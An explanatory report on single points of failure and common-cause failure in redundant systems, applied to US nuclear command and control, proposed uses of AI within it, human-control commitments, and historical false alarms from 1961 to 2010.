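# Single Points of Failure and Human Backup in AI-Dependent Militaries and Economies

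## What is a single point of failure, and why can a system with backups still have one?

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops a system or makes it act wrongly. Examples include the only bridge to a village and the internet connection that a shop's only till needs. The usual remedy is redundancy, which is having more than one way to do the same job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. A second bridge, a spare tyre and a torch kept for power cuts all provide redundancy.

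Armed forces and economies now do much of their work through AI models, cloud computing, satellites and software that many organisations share. Many of these systems have backups, but it is much less clear how many of the backups would survive whatever brought down the main system. That depends on whether the two are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. A traveller who sets two mains-powered alarm clocks has redundancy without independence, because a power cut in the night would stop both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several backups fail at once for the same reason. If one of the clocks ran on a battery, it would still work during the power cut.

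On 28 August 2023, the flight-plan software at NATS, Britain's air traffic service, stopped at 08:32 after receiving a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. A rare combination of attributes in the plan led the software to calculate an exit point from UK airspace that came before the entry point. The backup was physically separate and had its own power and data feeds, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware, BTW Media reported. It received the same message and stopped within about 20 seconds. Staff had to process flight plans manually, which cut capacity from 800 an hour to about 60, and more than 700,000 passengers suffered delays and cancellations, according to The Stack. The backup protected NATS against a fire or a severed cable, but not against a bug in the software that both systems ran.

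Graceful degradation means losing performance gradually as parts fail, instead of stopping at once. An escalator has this property, unlike a lift, because people can still walk up it when it breaks. *HR-31*, NASA's guidance on surviving any single failure, calls predictable degradation highly desirable because it leaves time to detect the fault and recover. The NATS failure fell between gradual decline and a complete stop. Sixty plans an hour could still be processed and controllers went on managing aircraft safely, but most of the capacity disappeared in under half a minute.

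### Parts in series and parts in parallel

Reliability is the probability that a part works when someone needs it, or for as long as they need it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the two basic formulas in its handbook chapter on product reliability. Parts are in series when all of them have to work, as with the battery, switch and bulb of a torch. Their reliabilities multiply:

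R(system) = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

Every part of a series is a single point of failure. If each of the torch's three parts works 99% of the time, the torch works 97% of the time. A series of fifty such parts works only about 60% of the time, even though each part is reliable.

Parts are in parallel when any one of them is enough. The system then fails only if they all fail, so the failure probabilities multiply instead:

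F(system) = F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ

If a part fails once in 100 demands, each extra copy makes total failure 100 times less likely. Two copies both fail once in 10,000 demands, and three all fail once in a million. These figures depend on the first assumption NIST lists, that all components operate independently of one another.

Real systems mix the two arrangements, and a set of parallel backups often has a component in series in front of it. NIST works through the case of a space probe whose computer lasts 30 months on average. The probe has a 45% chance of surviving a two-year mission. Adding a second computer, which stays off until the first one fails, raises the chance to 81%, but only if the switch between them always works. If the switch works nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 77%, and if it works half the time, to about 63%. In a starker example from NASA, backups of different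 designs all draw their power through one conduit, so anything that severs the conduit disables them all.

### When one cause strikes every backup

Many shared causes, unlike a conduit, don't show up on a drawing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civil nuclear power, describes several mundane ones in *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018). Nuclear plants keep emergency diesel generators in redundant sets. One generator failed to start in a monthly test because paint had bound two rods in its fuel linkage. Nobody had recently painted the other generator. In another case, a generator had to shut down 25 minutes into a test run because oil was leaking past a plastic shipping plug. The utility had never ordered the metal cap that belonged there, although its other four generators had theirs.

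The NRC attributes both of these failures to faulty procedures that applied to every generator in the set. The plants had failed to check that equipment worked after maintenance and to order and inspect the right parts. The NRC rejects the argument, often made by plant operators, that such failures are bad luck with a single machine. It also gives no credit for a backup that passes a test afterwards. A clean test shows only that the backup works today, and is weak evidence about what the same sloppy procedure would have done to it under a different maintenance schedule. An older NRC entry on non-random failures, *Item C-13*, lists other causes of the same result, including domino effects and the use of the same sensors for both control and protection.

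The standard way to put a number on all this is the beta-factor model. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, credit it to Fleming and describe it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Call each complete means of doing the job a channel, and suppose each channel fails with probability q per demand. The model splits q in two. A share β of the failures comes from causes that strike every channel together, and the rest, 1 − β, belongs to that channel alone. Both channels fail if the shared cause strikes, or if each happens to fail by itself on the same occasion:

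P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If two channels each fail once in 100 demands and β = 0.1, the shared term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each channel's chance of failing on its own is 0.009, so the chance that both do is 0.009² = 0.000081. The sum is 0.001081, or about 10.8 double failures in 10,000 demands, of which ten come from the shared term. Fully independent channels would have one. Once the first channel has failed, the chance that the second has also failed is about 11%, compared with 1% for independent channels.

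If a third identical channel is added, the second term becomes a cube, 0.000000729, but the shared term stays the same. The table shows how often the whole set fails in 10,000 demands when each channel fails once in 100.

| Share of failures that strike all channels (β) | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 30.5 | 30.0 |

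At β = 10%, adding a third channel removes less than a tenth of the failures, and going from three channels to ten would remove almost none of the rest. In effect, β adds a hidden part in series with the backups. That part fails once in 1,000 demands however many backups there are, so a system with plenty of backups can still have a single point of failure.

If the third channel instead has a completely different design, shares nothing with the other two, and fails one time in ten, all three fail together about 1.1 times in 10,000 demands. That is about one-ninth as often as with an identical third channel, even though the identical channel is more reliable on its own. NASA also distinguishes between similar and dissimilar redundancy. Its example of dissimilar redundancy is the Soyuz spacecraft, which can fall back on a ballistic re-entry if it loses its main attitude control.

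Lagos and Ávila give a typical range for β of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and more where the parts share their environment, design or maintenance. Analysts who lack failure records can use a scoring table instead. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which covers digital control systems in nuclear plants, uses one that goes back to Humphreys. The analyst grades the equipment in eight categories, adds up the points and divides by 51,000. The worst grade in every category gives β = 0.3 and the best gives 0.001. These estimates rest on structured judgment, so nobody should treat their third digit as meaningful.

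The model's β averages over many different causes, and the NRC concedes that the parameters in its own more detailed version can be too high or too low for any particular cause. It is also hard to predict from a figure for pairs how many components in a large group will fail together. Lagos and Ávila compared six models of shared failure, all set to the same β of 20% for any two components. In a system of 30 components, the average number that failed together at the first failure ranged from 1.24 to 6, depending on the model.

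Software is the hardest case. Hardware wears out at slightly different times even when the design is poor, but two copies of a program that read the same input will usually make the same mistake at the same moment. NASA calls this the "most insidious failure mode". Every copy meets the same unexpected condition, so the system meant to isolate a faulty computer has no healthy one to compare it with. For a bug like the one that stopped NATS, nearly all failures strike both channels, and a β of 0.1 would be far too low. The NRC (2024) has separate criteria for reviewing common-cause failures in digital control systems. Records of such failures are scarce, so any β for software is more of a guess than one for a diesel generator.

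### Failing to act and acting unordered

So far "failure" has meant that something didn't work when it should have, but a system can also fail by acting when it shouldn't. A smoke alarm can stay silent in a fire, or it can go off over burnt toast. NASA tells designers to plan for software that performs erroneously as well as software that stops, and its analysts list "must-work" and "must-not-work" functions separately. The distinction matters because a backup that helps with one kind of failure can make the other worse.

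Suppose an alarm channel misses 1% of real events and gives a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when nothing has happened. A system with two independent channels needs a rule for combining them. If an alarm from either channel is enough, the system misses a real event only when both channels miss it, which happens 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time. But when nothing has happened, both channels stay silent only 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time, so the false alarm rate rises to 1.99%. If both channels must sound the alarm, the system misses 1.99% of real events and its false alarm rate falls to 0.01%.

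| Rule | Missed signals | False signals |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Two channels, either is enough | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two channels, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Under the "either" rule, each channel is a single point of failure for false alarms, because one channel alone can make the system act wrongly. Adding the second channel removed the single point of failure for missed signals but added another for false alarms. Under the "both" rule, the second channel protects against false alarms, but either channel can block a real signal.

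The percentages also don't show how often each situation comes up. Real emergencies are rare, so nearly all checks happen when nothing is wrong. In 10,000 of those checks, the "either" rule produces about 199 false alarms and the "both" rule produces one. Whether 199 false alarms are a nuisance or a disaster depends on how people or machines respond to them. The dilemma is worst for nuclear command networks, which must let genuine orders through and block false ones.

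Two-out-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error, but it needs a third channel and works this well only if the channels are independent. If shared causes give β = 0.1 for each kind of error, the 0.03% in the last row becomes about 0.12%. The pair that must agree fares even worse. Its false signals rise about elevenfold, from 0.01% to 0.11%, while its missed signals barely fall, from 1.99% to 1.89%. The pair still gives far fewer false signals than a single channel would.

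Some designers settle the choice in advance by making a channel shut itself down when it can't trust its own output. According to Computer Weekly, the final report of the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, found that the primary system "acted as programmed" when it put itself into maintenance mode, so strictly speaking it had not failed. For air traffic, no output is probably better than wrong output. But the primary and its backup, both working as designed, left the country without automatic processing of flight plans.

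### Three tests

Calling something a single point of failure is easy, and people do it loosely. Three questions make the charge specific enough to check.

1. Does everything pass through this part? The part may be a machine, a cable, a supplier or a person, and the question needs asking twice, once for a part that goes dead and once for a part that produces a wrong output. A part that cannot block a real signal may still be able to send a false one.

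2. Do its backups share its weakness? Separate buildings and separate power supplies count for something, but only against fires and power cuts. The check has to cover software, input data, maintenance staff and suppliers too. It also applies to human backups. NASA warns that manual control may not survive the failure as a backup if the crew member exercises it through part of the same faulty software, because both routes have a point in common.

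3. Can something else take over in time? NASA counts a system with no redundancy at all as failure tolerant if it can recover before the "time to effect", the moment at which the fault turns into a catastrophe. Restarting a flight computer may be fine during a long cruise and useless during a landing.

The answer to the third question can differ for two jobs that depend on the same part. When the NATS software stopped, manual processing took over soon enough to keep aircraft safe, but far too slowly to keep them on schedule.

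## How does a nuclear command network work, and where does AI enter it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network that warns of an attack, supports the decision about how to respond and carries nuclear orders to the forces. The American network is the best documented. It has more than 250 components, ranging from satellites and command aircraft to undersea cables and ordinary telephone lines, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). The armed services added pieces over seven decades as new threats appeared, with no overall design, and many of the pieces are old.

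The network has to meet a requirement known as "always/never". When the president orders a launch, the weapons must always work, even in the middle of a nuclear attack. Without that order they must never work, even if there is an accident, a fault or a disobedient officer. These requirements conflict, because an extra route for launch orders can also carry a false one, and an extra check can also stop a real one.

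The US network applies a different rule at each stage. Two kinds of sensor should confirm a warning before commanders fully trust it. A launch order goes out by several routes at once, and only one needs to get through. At the receiving end, two people must agree that the order is genuine before they can launch.

### From the first warning to the launch crews

If another country fired missiles at the United States, the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) would detect the heat of the rocket engines within minutes of liftoff. Large radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain would pick up the missiles after the engines burned out, as they coasted through space. According to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), an intercontinental attack may leave only 15 to 30 minutes between warning and impact, and a launch from a nearby submarine may leave only a few.

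Specialists call the two-sensor rule dual phenomenology. The Pentagon describes it as requiring "two independent information sources using different physical principles", and issued guidance to this effect after false alarms in 1979 and 1980. Reflected sunlight may look like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite, but a radar would find no missile. Because the sensors work so differently, the share of errors that affect both (the β of the beta-factor model) should be small. However, requiring both sensors delays confirmation until the missile enters a radar's view, which uses up some of the available minutes.

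Radar coverage also has gaps. The United States closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and Hays points out that China tested a weapon in 2021 that could approach from the south. Radar might confirm such an attack late or not at all. The rule also doesn't govern every step of the process, since Hays thinks a SBIRS detection alone might be enough to wake the president.

Several commands share the work. Vice Admiral Richard Correll, who has since become head of US Strategic Command, described the division in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) handles aerospace warning, US Space Command manages the sensors, and Strategic Command runs nuclear operations and is responsible for NC3. During the Cold War, the government deliberately separated the people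 who assessed attacks from those who controlled the bombers and missiles, which made it harder for a mistaken warning to lead directly to a launch.

As evidence of an attack builds, officers hold a series of scripted conferences over secure lines. In the first, they assess the warning data. If the evidence grows stronger, a missile attack conference brings in the president, the secretary of defense, Strategic Command and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A final conference oversees the sending of any order.

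Only the president can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with the "football", a briefcase that holds war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit", then chooses a prepared option or one that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis. The government deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning of an attack, after the first explosions, or only once the attack was over.

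The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, working with Strategic Command, turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order that crews check against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must verify the order and act on it, and no one knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. Most US weapons also have a permissive action link, an electronic lock that opens only with the right code. Commanders can call a bomber back after takeoff, but nobody can recall or disable an intercontinental missile in flight.

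Those codes make it safe enough to send an order by many routes, because a forged message sent over an open radio channel will fail if its codes are wrong. But every route relies on the same codes and the same staff who turn a decision into a message. An error in either would reach every recipient at once and still pass authentication.

The president is a single point of failure by design, since every order has to come from one person. As a partial backup, a senior officer aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations if the ground command centres stop working, under classified rules for passing on authority.

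### Backups, and what they still have in common

On the ground, the Pentagon's command centre has alternates inside Raven Rock Mountain in Pennsylvania and at Strategic Command's headquarters in Omaha, Nebraska. The Cheyenne Mountain complex in Colorado was built into rock to keep missile warning going through an attack. Two types of aircraft back up these sites. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can carry the president or the secretary of defense and serve as a flying headquarters. The E-6B does three jobs:

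- It relays orders to submerged submarines through a long wire that trails behind it.
- It serves as a command post, with a battle staff of about 20.
- It carries the Airborne Launch Control System, which lets its crew send launch commands to land-based missiles.

Hays credits this last job with "eliminating single points of failure in the command architecture". Land-based missiles normally take their launch commands from crews in underground control centres. If only those crews could launch them, an attacker could disable the missiles by destroying the control centres or cutting their links. The aircraft provides a second route, so the missiles can still be launched if the ground route fails. This serves the "always" half of the requirement, but the second route must also be guarded to meet the "never" half.

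"Eliminating" is too strong for the network as a whole, as Hays's own list of weaknesses shows. Both aircraft need airbases, tankers for refuelling and airspace where they won't come under fire. Because the E-6B does three jobs, a design fault that grounded the fleet would interrupt all three. According to Cortino and Murphy, the Navy expects to replace it in the late 2020s with the E-130J, which will serve the submarine force. The E-4B's successor should arrive in the mid to late 2030s.

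The radio links are more varied, which is a form of dissimilar redundancy. Orders travel by ultra-high-frequency radio, by very-low-frequency signals from the E-6B, and by extremely-high-frequency links through the protected Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, which resist jamming. The very-low-frequency signals penetrate seawater, so a submarine can receive an order without surfacing and giving itself away. Nuclear explosions can disturb the atmosphere enough to black out some radio links, but they don't affect every band equally.

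Geographic clustering removes some of that protection. Hays names Washington and Colorado Springs as choke points because so many critical sites are near them. One coordinated attack, natural disaster or electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can wreck electronics) could damage several supposedly separate facilities at once.

Missile warning has a similar weakness in space because it depends on a few large satellites in predictable orbits. General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called them "big, fat, juicy targets". The Space Force plans to replace the six SBIRS satellites with four new ones, plus two more for the polar region, so the replacements alone won't spread the risk much. The Pentagon is also adding many smaller tracking satellites in other orbits. These would be harder to destroy as a group, but they lack the certification required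 for nuclear systems.

### Six places where AI could enter

Whether NC3 already contains AI depends on what counts as AI. Computers have processed air-defence radar data since the 1950s, and by the 1970s software was picking out missile plumes in infrared satellite data. These programs follow rules that engineers wrote. Machine-learning systems instead find patterns in examples, and generative AI produces new text or images. According to the Federation of American Scientists' workshop summary *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), rule-based AI is already in use at several points in the US network, the United States is probably exploring machine learning, and it is unclear whether generative AI is under consideration.

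Secrecy makes any list of uses provisional. The table gives the public status of each entry point.

| Entry point | What goes in | What comes out | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | Satellite, radar and intelligence data | One picture of possible threats, or an assessment that an attack is under way | Rule-based software in service; newer methods tested |
| Decision support | Warnings, status of forces, intelligence | Summaries, predicted enemy reactions, ranked options | In development |
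| Planning | Targets, available weapons, enemy forces | Draft strike options, or revised plans after an attack | Proposed |
| Communications routing | A message's destination and the state of each link | A route for the message | Proposed |
| Maintenance | Equipment records and readings | Predicted breakdowns and repair dates | Reported in use, with few details |
| Cyber defence | Network activity | Alerts, or automatic blocking and rerouting | Work under way |

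Of AI's uses in nuclear command, sensor fusion has the longest record. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe early-warning software that uses rules to identify a launch and its path, then passes the result to human operators for validation. They also cite NORAD's Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. That data used to sit in separate systems, so operators couldn't see it all together. It is unclear how much of Pathfinder's output reaches the formal assessment of a nuclear attack. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI that tells missile tracks apart in cluttered surroundings. Using AI to decide from moment to moment which radar follows which missile is still only a plan.

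Decision support is the use of AI closest to the president. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, announced that the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". Hays nonetheless finds no explicit US policy decision to put AI at the critical decision points of NC3. Supporters hope that faster analysis would give leaders more time to think. Some participants in the workshop run by the Federation of American Scientists worried that quick analysis could instead encourage quick decisions. They also noted other ways to give leaders more time, and knew of no agreed method for comparing them with AI.

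Cotton has made a similar case for using AI in planning. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that if a president asked how to carry out an instruction, Cotton would rather promise options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. Hays sees a further use after an initial strike, when AI could help work out which forces and radio links had survived. But the workshop participants rated planning as one of the riskier uses, because it needs large amounts of factual data. Planners can measure a missile's range, but they have no record of a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed sides from which a model could learn how an enemy would respond.

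Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, proposes using AI in communications to find the "fastest and most secure pathway" from the decision-maker to the forces. He argues that a human operator couldn't tell which of a hundred links an enemy had compromised. Current practice avoids the problem by sending the order along several paths at once. Hays rates automatic rerouting as a medium risk because it could accidentally leave out key decision-makers and shift authority to whoever was still connected.

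Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance among AI's current uses, whereas Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force described it in 2025 as something AI tools "could" do. Hays and the workshop participants consider this use low-risk, which seems right for a single antenna or generator. But a model that misjudged one type of part could cause problems wherever that part was installed, much as faulty procedures did with the emergency generators.

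The most recent public evidence of activity is in cyber defence. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) report progress on using AI in NC3 cybersecurity, although they think nuclear applications overall are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence, planning and office work. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, has worked on software agents that defend networks on their own. Blocking a suspicious connection is a modest step, whereas a system that detects deception and automatically triggers retaliation falls in Hays's highest risk group.

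These six entry points have no simple order from safe to dangerous. Hays rates AI that flags a faulty sensor as low-risk, and AI that sorts the information reaching a command centre as medium-risk because it changes what leaders see. Hays rates an opaque model as high-risk when its threat assessment drives a decision to launch on warning. All three could use similar techniques on much the same data.

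### How conventional systems reach nuclear decisions

AI can also influence a nuclear decision from outside NC3. For example, an image-recognition program built for conventional warfare might wrongly indicate that an enemy has moved its mobile missiles out of their garrisons. An analyst could include this finding in a summary, and a commander who read it could mention it in a conference with the president. The program's mistake would then reach the president even if the nuclear network itself contained no machine learning. Such tools already exist. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to surveillance data, and Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran.

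A programme called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) would make these connections routine. It aims to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the US armed services and their allies. AI is used mainly in the second of its three stages, "sense, make sense, act", where software organises incoming information for commanders. Hays describes CJADC2 as focused on conventional operations. But Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that integrating NC3 is one of the five lines of effort in the strategy for CJADC2's US-only predecessor, JADC2. The Pentagon therefore intends to connect the conventional and nuclear networks more closely.

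Much of the equipment already serves both nuclear and conventional forces. The AEHF satellites are nuclear-certified but mostly carry conventional traffic. An enemy who attacked them to disrupt a conventional campaign would also be attacking the nuclear network, and Washington might not believe this was unintentional.

Commercial systems blur the boundary further. Cortino and Murphy note that NC3 relies on commercial as well as government communications, and the Pentagon wants to combine commercial and military satellites. Certification is a formal process for showing that a nuclear system will do exactly what its designers intended, even under attack, and it suits a closed system with known parts. According to Hays, the military is deploying mixed networks faster than anyone is working out how to certify them, and it isn't clear how much weight an uncertified satellite's data should have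 in an attack assessment.

### Russia, China and the promises of human control

Much less is publicly known about Russia and China. Hays advises American planners to expect increasingly sophisticated AI in both countries' nuclear networks, but this is a planning assumption, not evidence that such AI is in service. Russia inherited a partly automatic retaliation system from the Soviet Union, and its present condition is uncertain. Participants in the workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists feared that, given such uncertainty, a government might assume the worst, that its rival had connected its launchers directly to its warning sensors.

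American commitments have become more explicit as interest in AI has grown. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, didn't mention AI directly, as Mishra and Reiner observe. In section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human actions. The section also covers the validation of communications from command authorities, which is relevant to proposals to let AI route or check orders. Because this is a statement of policy, its effect depends on what the Pentagon writes into its requirements and tests.

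Strategic Command went further in March 2025, promising that a person would stay "in the loop" for every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. A human in the loop is a person who must act before the system can carry out a step. The meaning is fairly clear for executing a decision, because people must authenticate the order and launch the weapon. "Informing" is harder to interpret, because it could mean that an analyst must confirm every track a fusion program produces, or only that an officer must read the final summary before passing it on.

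Military officers also have different steps in mind when they talk about a human in the loop. At a symposium in early 2025, Neuman wanted a human in the loop to check that data was correct. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, on the same panel, assured the audience that the human would be the president, who would decide whether to use the weapon. TWZ summarised the officials' position as keeping people in "or at least on the loop". A person on the loop supervises the machine without having to approve each step. The United States could keep Gebara's promise without anyone doing the checking that Neuman described.

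The best-known international commitment has the same limit. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out letting a machine make the decision, but does not limit how much of the information behind it machines may produce. Britain, France and the United States made similar political statements in 2022, so Russia is the only one of the five major nuclear powers that has not made one.

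Governments disagreed about the wording when they submitted views on autonomous weapons for a report by the UN secretary-general in 2024. China stressed every country's responsibility to manage the risks of military AI, and Russia proposed a definition and legal limits. The United States argued that "human in the loop" is a misleading phrase because many weapons in common use already operate with little human involvement. Less than a year later, US Strategic Command used the same phrase in its promise about nuclear weapons. Cortino and Murphy found that, as of May 2026, no legal framework bound nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop.

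Correll has kept up Cotton's push for AI since taking over Strategic Command, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025). Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Correll described integrating AI and autonomous systems as part of the current modernisation effort at the command's annual Deterrence Symposium in August 2026. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he also called for coordinating autonomous systems with human control, though he was speaking about warfare in general.

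Even a binding agreement would be hard to check. Under a 1987 treaty that banned some types of missile, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a forbidden Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable test exists for AI. An inspector could count the people in a command centre, but would have no accepted way to measure how much they relied on the software.

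## How did warning and command networks fail before AI, and what caught the errors?

Warning and command networks relied on computers, shared cables and hurried staff long before machine learning. Five failures between 1961 and 2010 show how their backups performed. Official records or reports from the time describe the four American cases, but the Soviet case is known largely from later recollection.

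### November 1961: every line through one relay

Before dawn on 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis, a signal board at Strategic Air Command (SAC) headquarters in Omaha indicated trouble with two radar stations that watched for missiles crossing the Arctic. SAC ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Its officers tried to check with air-defence headquarters in Colorado Springs and found the lines dead. Duplicate circuits were supposed to make an accidental loss of all contact impossible. Fryklund (1962) reported in *4-Minute Nightmare*, in the Washington Star, that the officers expected a Soviet attack to begin with those radars. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered the alert bombers to their runways with hydrogen bombs on board.

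The radar stations in Greenland and Alaska each had two communication routes, but all four ended at Colorado Springs, which supplied SAC's display. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history from the Air Force's Air Defense Command (ADC), describes the two routes from Thule, in Greenland. One used a submarine cable to Newfoundland and then microwave relays by way of New York, Georgia and Texas. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and Labrador, then used commercial circuits. Fryklund reported that the backup lines "all ran together at one point", and that the trouble occurred there. Chiles (2014), in *DEFCON Diaries*, places the fault at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs, and blames a telephone technician's error.

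Contact returned after just over four minutes, but Power let the bombers finish moving, and half of SAC's bombers were ready to take off within 12½ minutes of his order. Chiles adds that SAC used short-wave radio to establish that no attack had taken place.

In a more dramatic version, a B-52 flying near Thule reached the radar station by radio, and Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* credits this contact alone with averting a response. Fryklund's account, written four months after the event, mentions no such bomber. It also explains that bombers would have turned back unless they received a second order, so the radio contact would not have been the only safeguard. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation says SAC lost contact with three radar stations, but the third, in Yorkshire, was not operating until September 1963.

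The relay went dead without sending a false message, but SAC had good reason to treat silence as a sign of attack. Even a part that can fail only by going silent can cause a false alarm if the people at the other end expect an enemy to destroy it first.

### November 1979: a test scenario on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter, in a memo enclosed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that a test scenario had entered NORAD's live warning display. Nothing about it looked false at first. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. A Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would have included Carter.

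The backup was a second data path, through which some sensors sent their readings directly to SAC and the Pentagon as well as to NORAD. Within a minute, officers there had noticed that NORAD's picture didn't match. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while working satellites and radars showed nothing. The conference dismissed the attack in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation gives eight minutes, counting until NORAD declared itself confident that there was no attack.

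Doubts about the warning may have reached senior officials more slowly than the warning itself. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes a second-hand account from a memoir by Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary. According to Gates, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200, and was a minute away from phoning Carter when a third call cancelled the warning.

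Many retellings, including one by the Union of Concerned Scientists, say that a technician caused the failure by loading a training tape and that missile crews went on the highest alert. Brown wrote in his memo that no US nuclear forces raised their alert level. The National Security Archive rejects the tape story. Software for testing NORAD's new computers had somehow got into the regular display. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that nobody could reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

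NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but didn't get the money. After the alarm, Brown assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had eliminated any chance of a repeat. But on 5 and 6 March 1980, test data twice entered the warning system by other routes as real data. A general was overseeing the test both times, according to the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980).

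### June 1980: stray twos

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts so they could tell their lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In early summer 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages apparently began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, which was too brief for anyone to act. On 3 June the count jumped from 2 to 200, and in less than two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, reports that the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles twelve minutes after SAC's first false display that day. Soon afterwards it showed 220 that had supposedly landed. NORAD's screen received its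 data by a different route and stayed clear, so its staff couldn't see the false data they were sending.

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the incident, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), gives three reasons why officers disbelieved the screens within minutes: the sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Ending the incident took longer. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference automatically triggered other precautions, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack. Strategic Air Command stood down 33 minutes after the first false display.

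NORAD added a software check to catch any repeat of the fault. On 6 June the fault returned while engineers were trying to reproduce it. The new check missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a standby computer with completely different hardware and software, an approach called dissimilar redundancy. Its staff also got a display of outgoing messages.

SAC also changed its rule for alerting bombers. Until then, any indication of attack had been enough. According to Budura's 1980 NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC would now wait until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence or until it received data directly from the sensors. This made false alerts less likely but could delay the response to a real attack.

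### September 1983: an officer's doubt

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's warning satellites reported that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles. Ground radars were the intended backup, but they couldn't check the report until any missiles rose above the horizon. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to judge it before then.

Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, writes that Petrov distrusted a system he knew to be new and untested, and didn't report the alert to his superiors. Petrov later said that he did phone them, but to report a false alarm. He also recalled thinking that a real first strike would involve far more missiles. By his accounts, he decided within minutes, though the timing is less certain than in the American cases.

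Petrov did the opposite of what automation bias predicts, though Getto presents the incident as proof that automation bias nearly ended the world. Petrov's example proves that a person can overrule a warning computer, but not that most officers would have.

### October 2010: one centre blocks the rest

On 23 October 2010, F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles. Five launch control centres usually controlled ten missiles each, but a single centre could control all 50, so the squadron had ample backup if a centre failed.

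The centres took turns to query the missiles over a shared network. One of them "didn't wait to take its turn", an Air Force spokesman said in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the resulting jam to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. The four spare centres could not help while the fifth kept transmitting out of turn.

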